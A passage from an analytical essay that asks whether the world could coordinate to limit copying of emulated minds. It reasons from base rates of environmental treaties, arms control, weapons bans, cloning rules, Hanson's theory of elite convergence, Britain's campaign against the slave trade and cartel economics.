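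The High Seas Treaty has gone much better. It allows its members to create protected areas in waters that belong to no country. It reached the required 60 ratifications in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026 (High Seas Alliance, *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*). It had 100 parties by September 2026 (High Seas Alliance, *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties*, 2026) and 101 by October (Actu Alt Plus, *Traité haute mer : que décide la COP1 de janvier 2027 ?*, 2026), about half the world's states. Members have had to give up little so far, because their first conference is not until January 2027. Agreement will be harder when they try to close a valuable fishing ground, especially if some of the fleets there come from countries that have not joined.

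### What base rate follows

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of similar cases. For environmental treaties, it depends heavily on what counts as success.

| Agreement | Nearly every state accepted limits | Members mostly complied | The profitable activity nearly stopped worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kyoto Protocol | No | Yes | No |
| Paris Agreement | Yes, but they chose their own | Often late | No |
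| Whaling moratorium | No | Yes, as objectors are exempt | Yes, but largely for other reasons |

Two of the four treaties succeeded on participation and three on compliance. Only the Montreal Protocol clearly stopped a profitable activity, though a generous forecaster might also count whaling. The success rate is therefore between 25 and 75 percent, depending on the measure.

Limiting em copies would require success in the last column, where the evidence is thinnest. Even if these four agreements were a random sample, one success in four would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 81 percent. The sample isn't random, because these are famous cases that people chose to write about. A list of treaties also leaves out negotiations that never produced one. If the shipping and plastics talks both fail, counting them would lower the rate to one in six.

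The Montreal Protocol shows that worldwide restraint is possible, but it succeeded with few producers, a cheap substitute and a gas that anyone could detect in the air. Ems might meet the first condition, because few factories make the chips they would run on. The second is harder to meet, because ems would themselves be the cheap substitute for human workers, and employers who gave them up would have to go back to paying human wages.

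## What arms control shows about restraint between rivals

Disarming while a neighbour stays armed is riskier than giving up CFCs while a neighbour keeps making them, because the country could lose a war rather than just some money. Arms control is therefore closer to the copying example, in which a region that holds back soon faces a rival many times its size.

States have mostly declined to take the risk of limiting their arms. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) note that the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 percent of its output, largely without agreed limits. They find this puzzling because two rivals that both double their forces spend more without gaining on each other. The rivals could have agreed to keep their forces as they were and saved the money.

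The failure of rivals to agree on arms control is usually explained by each side's fear that the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, because a state can let inspectors in to prove that it is complying. If inspectors were certain to notice cheating at once, the other state could respond just as it would have without an agreement, so neither would need to trust the other.

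### Why inspection can be dangerous

An inspector who searches a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off and argue that it is the main obstacle to arms control.

In their model, state A watches state B, which could secretly try to build a new weapon. Each attempt costs B an amount *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, A detects it with probability *τ*. Let *G* be what B gains by having the weapon instead of being punished, and *S* the total that an agreement saves the two sides. A can offer B up to *S* as a reward for complying. Leaving out a small discount for delay, an agreement can deter B from cheating when

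(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the reward B can expect to lose, which A withdraws if it catches B or if the new weapon appears. The right side is what B can expect to gain. Suppose, using invented values, that *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, A needs to detect one failed attempt in three. If the chance is 20 percent, A needs to detect seven in eight. A therefore needs to watch a state with skilled engineers much more closely.

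Now suppose that to detect more than 60 percent of attempts, inspectors would have to visit so many of B's bases that A could use what they saw to win a quick war. B could safely accept the inspections needed for the lower figure but not for the higher one. If A requires the higher figure, the two sides reach no agreement, although both would be better off with one.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed in the Washington and London naval treaties to limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. The same governments never agreed on limits for armies or aircraft, because factories could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers. Inspectors had managed to police such limits in defeated Germany, but Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because they would have discovered how few military supplies it had. The head of its navy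 worried about revealing "the bareness of the cupboard" to France, which was relying on British protection.

Iraq, a sadder example, had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The worst disputes were over Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that guarded him, an office that had also hidden the weapons programmes. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was still hiding something, and the United States invaded in 2003.

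Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races in their three settings, the third being the Cold War, account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending in the past two centuries. The trade-off didn't necessarily cause all of that spending, since they show only that it sometimes blocked an agreement in each setting. They chose the settings for their variety, so the trade-off might have a smaller role across all failed negotiations. Iraq had another reason to resist permanent inspections, since it planned to restart its programmes when sanctions ended.

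NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, offers the blunter explanation that hostile states won't limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. In Coe and Vaynman's model, that alone wouldn't prevent a deal, because the stronger side could bargain for what its weapons would have won and save the expense. But the model assumes both sides know how a war or an arms race would turn out. Rivals who disagree about that may see no deal worth making.

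A limit on em copies would probably face a severe version of the trade-off. One data centre could run ems, a bank's software and weapons research, and an inspector with enough access to tell them apart would also see many secrets, unless new technology allowed a narrower check.

### Nuclear weapons

Governments have tried to limit weapons in very different circumstances.

| Agreement | Was the weapon useful to its main holders? | Did the major powers join? | How did cheating come to light? | How long did restraint last? |
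|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Very | No | It never took effect | It never began |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Very | Yes, but five could keep their weapons | Inspectors, spies and exiles | Since 1970, though North Korea left |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Doubtful | Yes | A leak and defectors | Since 1975 for most members, but the Soviet Union cheated from the start |
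| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Less than other weapons | Yes | Inspectors and samples from victims | Since 1997 for most members |
| US–Soviet and US–Russian limits, from 1972 | Very, but both had a surplus | Only those two | Satellites, other intelligence and inspectors | Until February 2026, with gaps |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Yes, for defending long borders | Not the United States, China or Russia | Evidence from the field | Since 1999, but five members have left |

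The Baruch Plan was the most ambitious proposal. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that a UN agency own or control every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with uranium mining. The agency would inspect every country, and no great power could veto punishment for violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

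The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the plan that December, and the proposal went no further. Trager writes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) that the Soviet Union would not accept strict monitoring and sanctions. That fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, but the order of the steps was also a problem. The United States would have given up its bombs last and would still have known how to make them, so Stalin had a reason to refuse even harmless inspections. He had his own bomb by August 1949.

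The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five states that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons while they negotiated about disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any, and in return got access to civilian nuclear technology under international inspection.

In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or even 25 might have them in the 1970s. About seven had them by the end of that decade, counting India, which had tested a device. Nine have them now. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

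It is hard to know how much of this the treaty achieved. Kennedy was giving a warning, and many of the countries he had in mind could have built a bomb but might never have chosen to. American allies such as Germany and Japan had less need for one because the United States promised to defend them, and American pressure helped stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Trager mentions critics who think the treaty did harm because sharing civilian technology helped some countries develop weapons.

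Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that Cold War arms control helped the United States and the Soviet Union contain challenges to their joint dominance. A treaty that stopped other countries from getting the bomb protected that dominance, so the two were willing to do the work of enforcing it, which benefited everyone else too.

Inspectors have a mixed record of catching cheats. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, but it hid much of its nuclear programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. An exile group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Inspectors did find in 1992 that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match their samples. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

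Under the 2015 agreement with Iran, inspectors watched reactors and centrifuge plants closely but did not monitor military bases. Coe and Vaynman think that Iran could not safely have accepted more monitoring, because access to the bases might have helped the United States choose targets. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. American intelligence would have known about these sites without inspections, but the attack will not reassure other governments that are nervous about admitting inspectors.

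### Germs and gas

More than 180 states have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. The United States had given them up in 1969, three years before the convention opened for signature. It had nuclear weapons, which were faster and more predictable. Trager suggests that some powerful countries' low opinion of biological and chemical weapons made the treaties banning them easier to agree on, and made checking compliance less essential.

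The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that administered it, took advantage of this to build the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed bad meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 described the programme to British intelligence, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect.

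Governments later spent years drafting an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it feared that inspectors would expose its defences against germ weapons and its companies' secrets. The trade-off between transparency and security arose again here, even though the United States did not want the weapon.

Trager still thinks the Biological Weapons Convention mattered. When he wrote, Syria was the only state that had recently claimed to have biological weapons, and no scientist could openly admit to working on them. He acknowledges that nobody can know what states would have done without the treaty. But the Soviet programme shows that a treaty can have almost universal membership and still be violated on an enormous scale.

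Chemical weapons had been more useful on the battlefield, and Trager says this is why their treaty includes monitoring. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and destroyed all of it under international inspection. The two largest holders, Russia and the United States, finished in 2017 and 2023. This is probably the largest verified disarmament in history. But these weapons were probably easier to give up because modern armies have masks and protective suits, and both countries kept nuclear weapons and precise conventional ones.

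The treaty lets any member demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another country at short notice. The host may cover up unrelated equipment, which is a sensible way to allow inspections while protecting other secrets. Yet in the treaty's first 25 years, no member demanded one of these inspections.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to respond with force. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some back, and UN-backed investigators concluded that its forces used sarin again in 2017. Chemical weapons were still useful against people without masks, and Syria's allies protected it from serious punishment. Samples from victims and the ground gave investigators evidence that no government could easily hide, but detection was not enough to stop the attacks.

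An international inspectorate could in principle solve the problem Coe and Vaynman describe by reporting only whether a state was complying. But they warn that rivals might infiltrate the inspectorate, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq. In 2018 the Dutch government caught four Russian intelligence officers trying to hack the headquarters of the international chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague.

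### American and Russian arsenals

Satellites avoided much of this difficulty because they let a state count its rival's missile silos without asking permission. Coe and Vaynman argue that better satellites explain why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile launchers in SALT I in 1972, after similar talks had failed in 1964. They suspect that satellites and electronic communications also explain why most arms control agreements date from the mid-twentieth century or later.

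Smaller missiles on mobile launchers were harder to count. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspecting any missile facility at any time. They then realised they couldn't accept this, because it would let Soviet inspectors into the most sensitive American factories. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 instead used closely defined inspections. At a Soviet factory, a sensor could identify departing missiles of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

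The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals 27 years after the first atomic bomb, and reductions came later. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today. Treaties account for only part of this fall, since the Cold War ended and both presidents made large cuts on their own initiative in 1991.

New START, agreed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. The Biden administration extended it for five years in 2021. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* describes how some experts wanted a shorter extension tied to talks on weapons the treaty did not cover. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits.

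New START expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a while, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. By August, the two countries had neither the old limits nor a new agreement.

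Including China is difficult because the arsenals are so unequal. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). A common ceiling of 1,550 would let China more than double its arsenal. Setting the ceiling at China's current level would require the United States and Russia to cut their stockpiles by almost 90 percent.

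Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to discuss nuclear risks and proliferation. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement included no steps towards limits. Trump told Fox News that morning that "you only need about ten" nuclear weapons, but said deep cuts would be hard for him. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Earlier in the year, the nuclear powers had raised spending on their arsenals, according to Yusupov's *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026).

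### Landmines and a dangerous neighbour

Canada and other supporters of a landmine ban decided not to wait for the major powers. They moved the negotiations out of a UN forum that required every state to agree, and 122 countries signed a complete ban on anti-personnel mines in December 1997. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have since finished destroying their stocks, which held more than 55 million mines. The United States, China and Russia never joined, but for years even the main holdouts largely avoided using these mines.

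Russia's war in Ukraine prompted five of its neighbours to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Finland had destroyed about a million mines to comply and now plans to acquire a million new ones, according to Overton (2026), in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*.

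These countries were in the same position as region A in the payoff table when only A limits copying. They had accepted this while an attack seemed unlikely. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty, so the danger did not make withdrawal inevitable.

A country's withdrawal from the mine ban treaty takes effect after six months, but not while that country is in an armed conflict (Human Rights Watch, *landmines action needed to reinforce ban*, 2025). This rule should stop members from leaving when they most want mines, but it also gives a government that fears war a reason to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine, already at war, has instead tried to "suspend" the treaty, which is unlawful according to Landmine Monitor (2025).

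Global Rift counts 162 remaining members, so the mine ban has lost only about 3 percent of its members. But the countries that left are among those with the most use for mines. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

### Slower spread, but no surrender of vital weapons

Nine countries have nuclear weapons. The other 184 members of the United Nations have none, although many of them could build some. Someone in 1963 who assumed that states would fail to coordinate would probably have predicted far more nuclear powers. A forecaster who treats competition as the default has to explain why there are so few, even if alliances and American pressure did more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty to limit the number.

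No treaty has yet removed a weapon that its main holders considered vital. Trager's general rule is that "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful." The largest powers gave up biological and chemical weapons when they had better ones, and they reduced their nuclear arsenals without giving up the ability to destroy each other.

The rule that states give up only weapons they don't consider vital is a little too strong. Admirals considered battleships vital in 1922, but Britain, the United States and Japan scrapped dozens of large warships, finished and unfinished, under the Washington treaty. The limits held for over a decade, until Japan refused to renew them. The rule also becomes circular if a weapon is judged not to be vital just because a state gave it up. A fair test needs evidence of what the state's generals thought before the treaty.

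The abstention of 184 states from nuclear weapons is less encouraging for a forecast about ems than it seems. North Korea's bomb has not made its economy grow, so other states can tolerate it more easily than they could tolerate a region whose economy grew because it allowed ems to be copied.

An em treaty on the nuclear model would also do little to protect wages. It would let a few leading powers run ems while they stopped everyone else from doing so. That might suit those powers, but copying ems inside even one of them could be enough to bring wages down.

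## Worldwide restraint without a treaty

As far as anyone knows, nobody has produced a cloned human baby, yet no worldwide treaty forbids it. A forecaster who counted only treaties would miss this kind of restraint, in which governments adopt much the same rules without negotiating them. Such restraint may cover more than treaties do, but it may last only where nobody badly wants to break the rules.

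### Cloned and edited babies

Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and governments were soon arguing about human cloning. In 2005 the UN General Assembly called on states to prohibit "all forms of human cloning inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity", wording that lets each state decide which forms to prohibit. The declaration is not binding and passed on a divided vote, according to *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* (2026). Langlois (2017) reports in *The global governance of human cloning* that member states of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, resisted the idea of a binding convention for several years. They became more willing in 2015, but there was still no practical progress when she wrote.

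The lack of a treaty against reproductive cloning seems to have made little difference. Many countries ban the practice, and countries without a national ban, such as the United States, have not become havens for it. Hanson notes that China did not defy the consensus, though many people expected it to.

Governments at the UN disagreed much more about cloning embryos for medical research. Some wanted the treatments it might produce, while others objected to destroying embryos. *Variations and voids*, a 2004 survey of cloning laws, mentions that Britain had just licensed its first project of this kind. Countries thus converged on opposing reproductive cloning, which offered them almost nothing, but split over the research that might lead to treatments. A country that cloned its best engineers would have to wait more than twenty years for the clones to grow up and then train them, whereas a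 copied em could start work at once with everything the original knew.

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* cites a survey of 39 countries, of which 25 banned the practice by law and four, including China, banned it through guidelines, which are harder to enforce. Nine had ambiguous rules, and one restricted the practice without banning it. The survey is several years old and leaves out most of the world's countries. *Comparative analysis of regulations and studies on stem cell therapies* (2024) also finds that most of the countries it compares prohibit heritable editing. South Korea can prosecute people who attempt it, while Japan allows some laboratory research but restricts reproductive use. Some European countries have also joined the Oviedo Convention, a regional treaty that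 bans heritable editing, so not all of this restraint has happened without a treaty.

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited embryos to protect the children of a father with HIV. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (2025) recounts that scientists in China and abroad condemned him and that several leading researchers called for a moratorium. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China later made the practice a crime. China would have gained very little by protecting him, because clinics could already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm. Most parents at risk of passing on a genetic disease can also have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one.

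Governments have been more flexible where the benefit is clearer. In 2015 Britain legalised mitochondrial replacement, which prevents some serious diseases by giving a child a little DNA from a third person. Daughters can pass this DNA on to their own children. The organisers of the 2018 summit on genome editing thought clinical trials were still too risky, but said it was time to work out a responsible route towards them.

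### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is a less clear case of restraint, because about 30 countries use it, though they all regulate it heavily. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power and China is building more reactors than any other country. Assadi suggests that a country could become more competitive by relaxing its nuclear rules, since it could use more energy without the illness and lost working hours that fossil fuel pollution causes.

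Suppose that electricity costs a country 3 percent of its output and that lighter regulation would cut the bill by a third. The country would gain 1 percent of output, once. A region whose economy doubled every month would grow by that much in about ten hours. (The figures for electricity are invented.)

Hanson thinks the world has lost much more than this. In *Will World Government Rot?* he says that strong regulation has greatly raised the nuclear industry's costs and curtailed its potential. If he is right, nearly every country has given up a large gain, and low stakes can't explain why. France is a poor test of his claim because it regulates reactors heavily too. It built most of its reactors in about 15 years and did not become richer than Germany, but that doesn't show what a country with much lighter rules would have gained.

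### Why would countries copy each other's rules?

In *The World Forager Elite*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson is puzzled that competition among dozens of nations doesn't prevent worldwide restraint, since a technology that one nation over-regulates should be more attractive to the others. He considers some special reasons why this didn't happen with nuclear power. Major powers may have put pressure on other countries because reactors are close to weapons technology, and few countries could build reactors at the necessary scale. He also cites the economist John Nye's suggestion that the first few nations to use a technology set standards that cautious regulators elsewhere don't like to defy.

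But Hanson sees the same convergence in aviation, human cloning and the allocation of radio frequencies, where other countries copied what he considers a bad American system. He thinks this happens because elites around the world talk to each other and form a consensus that national authorities then come under pressure to follow. Regulators go along because people will blame them far more for a failure if they did something unusual. He compares this to a band of hunter-gatherers who gossip about a problem until they agree, then all do the same thing because anyone who refused would lose status.

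A regulator's choice can be written as a simple inequality. Let *g* be what the country would gain by breaking with the common policy, *s* the share of that gain that helps the regulator's own career, *p* the chance of an accident and *D* the extra blame for having been different when it happens. The regulator conforms when

*sg* < *pD*

If *s* is 0.01, *p* is 0.02 and *D* is 50, the regulator turns down any gain below 100. This kind of imitation can therefore persist even when the country stands to lose a fair amount by it.

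Hanson's most dramatic example is the Covid pandemic. He writes that in early 2020 health authorities planned to treat the new virus like earlier ones, but then elites changed their minds and most of the world adopted lockdowns and masks. He adds that every country rejected alternatives such as challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. His account is too sweeping, since Sweden avoided a lockdown that spring and Britain ran a challenge trial the following year.

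He also chose examples in which policies match. Countries differ widely on genetically modified crops, which farmers grow on a huge scale in the United States and Brazil but not at all in most of Europe. Countries also differ on guns, abortion and the death penalty, about which elites everywhere have strong opinions. A fair test would include such cases.

Hanson observes that policy has varied far more over time than between countries, and takes this as a sign of a shared elite culture. One reader of his post offered a simpler explanation, that something terrible happens and politicians everywhere feel they must prevent it from happening again. This would also account for the pattern, because every government learns of a nuclear accident at about the same time.

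In *Staying Like Foragers* (Overcoming Bias, 2026), Hanson tested his broader claim that modern values have returned to those of foragers. He asked three language models to list cultural changes in the West and classify each one. Of the changes from the past century that the models could classify, 89 percent moved towards forager ways, compared with 37 percent of those from 1400 to 1726. However, the models selected the changes as well as classifying them, and a change in Western values doesn't show that governments elsewhere copy Western rules.

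### From shared opinions to a world government

In *Abstract Views Are Coming*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls this elite "a close substitute" for a world government. The elite leaves many subjects alone and tends to take up those with strong moral overtones. He hopes future elites will be better trained and think more abstractly, and so make more sensible rules.

He is much more worried about a formal world government. In an early post on Overcoming Bias, he argued that the world would probably try one soon and that, with no outside threats, it could preserve itself even if it did harm. But he thought the first attempt might collapse, because a world government would probably promise more than it could deliver and, without foreign enemies, would inspire less loyalty than nations do.

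*Will World Government Rot?* adds the danger that global governance could slowly decay. As programmers patch a large piece of software, its parts come to depend on each other so much that it becomes hard to change, and eventually they discard it and write a new one. Legal systems also grow more tangled with age, though rulers occasionally simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Hanson leaves open whether global governance would decay like software or renew itself like an industry with many competing firms.

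Informal coordination already weakens that sort of competition. When every country follows the same policy, nobody finds out whether another would have worked better.

### Can Hanson's two forecasts both be right?

*The Age of Em* assumes lightly regulated markets. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* (Overcoming Bias), however, Hanson writes that the world already has "pretty strong global coordination" that enforces global norms through local laws. He expects much stronger global governance over the coming centuries and adds that it "certainly happens in Age of Em". Both can be true if ems live under a powerful government that leaves wages alone. But an elite that can discourage cloning everywhere might also object to a market that pays copied minds a subsistence wage.

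The convergence that Hanson describes weakens the argument that some region will always permit copying. Suppose that each of 200 regions has a 2 percent chance of permitting it. The chance that at least one does is about 98 percent if they decide independently, but only 2 percent if they all follow a single decision. Real regions would fall somewhere in between, but a forecaster who treats them as 200 separate chances ignores this convergence.

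His later essays describe an even stronger convergence. Overcoming Bias' *Our Big Oops* describes how hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones and then to "a single dominant elite world monoculture". He writes that human-level AI or ems would add to the pressure on cultures to adapt only if they were free to develop their own cultures. In Overcoming Bias' *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he forecasts that their wages will fall to subsistence "if regulation allows that", a new condition that critics of the em forecast could accept. He also sees a prospect of humans imposing strong controls on them, at least for a while.

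Hanson offers two ways the condition might be met. In *The World Forager Elite* he says that forager values would probably decline in an age of ems. This could explain why restrictions would not return once ems were common, but not how the first region would come to permit copying while those values were still strong.

The other, in Overcoming Bias' *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, is more promising. Most people don't want capitalism to control more of human life, but they seem more willing to let it run much of the world of AIs. Hanson thinks people could prevent this if they loved AIs enough to protect them from markets, or feared them enough to force them to follow human culture. He presents his solution as a hope, and it depends on people's attitudes staying between these extremes. If the world really has one elite culture, a swing toward either extreme could affect nearly every country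 at once.

### How Britain suppressed the slave trade

Imitation did little to end the Atlantic slave trade. Parliament banned British participation in 1807 and expected other countries to follow quickly, but traders from those countries took over much of the business. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimate that Britain's sixty-year campaign against the trade led to about 5,000 British deaths and reduced national income by an average of nearly 2 percent a year.

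| Source of loss, 1808–67 | Percentage of national income a year |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55 |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05 |

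Kaufmann and Pape give the total as 1.78 percent, although these items add up to 1.95 percent. With either total, Britain lost far more by giving up profitable business than by policing other countries.

The policing had limited success for decades because slavers could escape British patrols by changing flags. An average of 525,000 slaves crossed the Atlantic in each decade from 1811 to 1850. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), which summarises new archival work by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, reports that the patrols used more than 14 percent of the Royal Navy's fleet at their peak. They captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, equal to about 7 percent of the number shipped from 1811 to 1850.

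The biggest change came when Brazil, the largest remaining market, passed a law against the slave trade in 1850. In 1845 Britain had authorised its navy to seize Brazilian slave ships, and in 1850 it fought a short war with Brazil. Cuba began to enforce its own ban in 1867, also under British pressure. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80 percent of the trade, and independent French and American decisions with the rest.

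Treaties played a part too. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, calls them a linchpin of the effort and notes that international courts sometimes enforced them. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes the result as one of the first international treaty regimes. But Britain never persuaded every maritime nation to let it search their ships, and coercion closed the last big markets. Expected coercion may have mattered as well, though an outsider could easily mistake its effects for imitation. Denmark decided to end its slave trade before Britain did, partly because its officials expected Britain and France to do the same soon and then pressure smaller countries.

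Britain's willingness to pay for the patrols was not inevitable. Gwee and Tan studied parliamentary votes on whether to end them and found that moral principle best explained support for the patrols. Kaufmann and Pape put more weight on party politics. The Protestant Dissenters at the core of the movement wanted to reform English society as a whole. Their three largest groups made up only about 6 percent of adults by the mid-1830s, but they sometimes held the balance between the main parties. Under a different party system, Britain might have given up the patrols even with the same navy.

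### Would such restraint survive a large payoff?

Low stakes best explain the restraint on cloning, and probably most of the restraint on genome editing. Imitation better explains the restraint on nuclear power, if the gain from lighter rules is as large as Hanson believes. The slave trade is the only one of these cases in which restraint prevailed against people who were making a great deal of money, and a dominant power imposed it.

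The regulator in the earlier example would turn down any gain below 100, but if the gain from permitting ems doubled every month, it would soon exceed 100. Heads of government would probably step in sooner, since they would get more credit for growth than a regulator would. For imitation to maintain worldwide restraint, governments would have to keep the first region from starting, or stop it while it was still small.

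A dominant power could impose worldwide restraint by force, but it could not take as long as Britain did to suppress the slave trade. British producers supplied 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805 but only 15 percent by 1850, because Britain stayed out of the slave economy. It could bear this loss because West Indian sugar had been worth only about 4 percent of its national income, and losing the market did not end its command of the sea. Brazil kept importing slaves for 43 years after Britain stopped trading in them, but by the end it was no closer to defeating the Royal Navy.

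## How long cartels last

A cartel is a group of producers that agree to limit competition so they can charge more. Its members usually have nobody to enforce their agreement, whereas Britain could send warships after slave traders who defied it. Most countries now ban such agreements, so members can't ask a court to uphold one, and each of them can make more money by quietly breaking it. Economists have dated the beginning and end of hundreds of cartels, which gives forecasters many more cases than a handful of famous treaties would.

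### Why cheating pays

Suppose ten firms make the same product, each unit costs $10 to make, and customers buy 110 − *p* units at a price of *p* dollars. Competition pushes the price down to $10, and the firms make no profit. If they all agree to charge $60, they sell 50 units and make a total profit of $2,500, the highest possible. Each firm gets $250. But a firm that charges $59 while the others charge $60 attracts every customer, sells 51 units and earns $2,499.

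The other firms will notice that their customers have gone and will cut their own prices. As with the two regions that choose every year whether to permit copying, cheating then pays only if the firm is impatient enough. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, work out how patient the members must be. Let *π* be the monopoly profit in each period, *n* the number of equal firms and *δ* the discount factor, which is what a dollar in the next period is worth to a firm today. A firm that keeps to the agreement gets *π*/*n* in every period, which is worth

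(*π*/*n*)(1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …) = *π* / (*n*(1 − *δ*))

A cheat gets *π* once. If competition then returns for good, it gets nothing afterwards. Keeping to the agreement is at least as good as cheating when *π* / (*n*(1 − *δ*)) ≥ *π*, which simplifies to

*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain a cartel, and ten firms need 0.9. A cartel of 190 members, roughly the number of states in the world, needs about 0.995. The threshold rises because each member of a larger cartel has a smaller share to lose and more of the market to gain by cheating.

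This assumes that the others notice after one period. If it takes them *k* periods, the cheat collects the whole profit *k* times, and the condition becomes *δ*^*k* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*, or

*δ* ≥ (1 − 1/*n*)^(1/*k*)

Each period in the table is one month. The last column shows how long cheating would have to go unnoticed to be profitable if the members discount the future at 5 percent a year.

| Equal members | Lowest *δ* if the others notice after a month | Lowest *δ* if they notice after a year | Longest safe delay at 5 percent |
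|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.944 | 14 years |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.991 | 2 years |
| 190 | 0.995 | 0.9996 | 39 days |

Two patient members hardly need to watch each other, but a cartel of 190 must catch a cheat within weeks. Higher returns elsewhere would shorten that time. If members could double their money every month by investing in an em economy, and the cartel's profits didn't grow, the 190 members would have to catch a cheat in less than six hours.

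### When the members are unequal states

States differ enormously in size. Ivaldi and colleagues show that when two firms have unequal market shares, the smaller one, with share *s*, needs a discount factor of at least 1 − *s*. A member with 1 percent of the market would need 0.99, even with only one partner.

However, that result assumes that a tiny member could supply the whole market as soon as it cheated. If the member can sell at most *m* times its quota, and the price doesn't fall while it does so, it needs a discount factor of only *δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*m* to keep to the quota. For an oil state that could pump 20 percent more than its quota, that minimum is about 0.17. This helps to explain how a dozen oil exporters can stay together. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the region that permits copying, because the amount that region can sell keeps growing.

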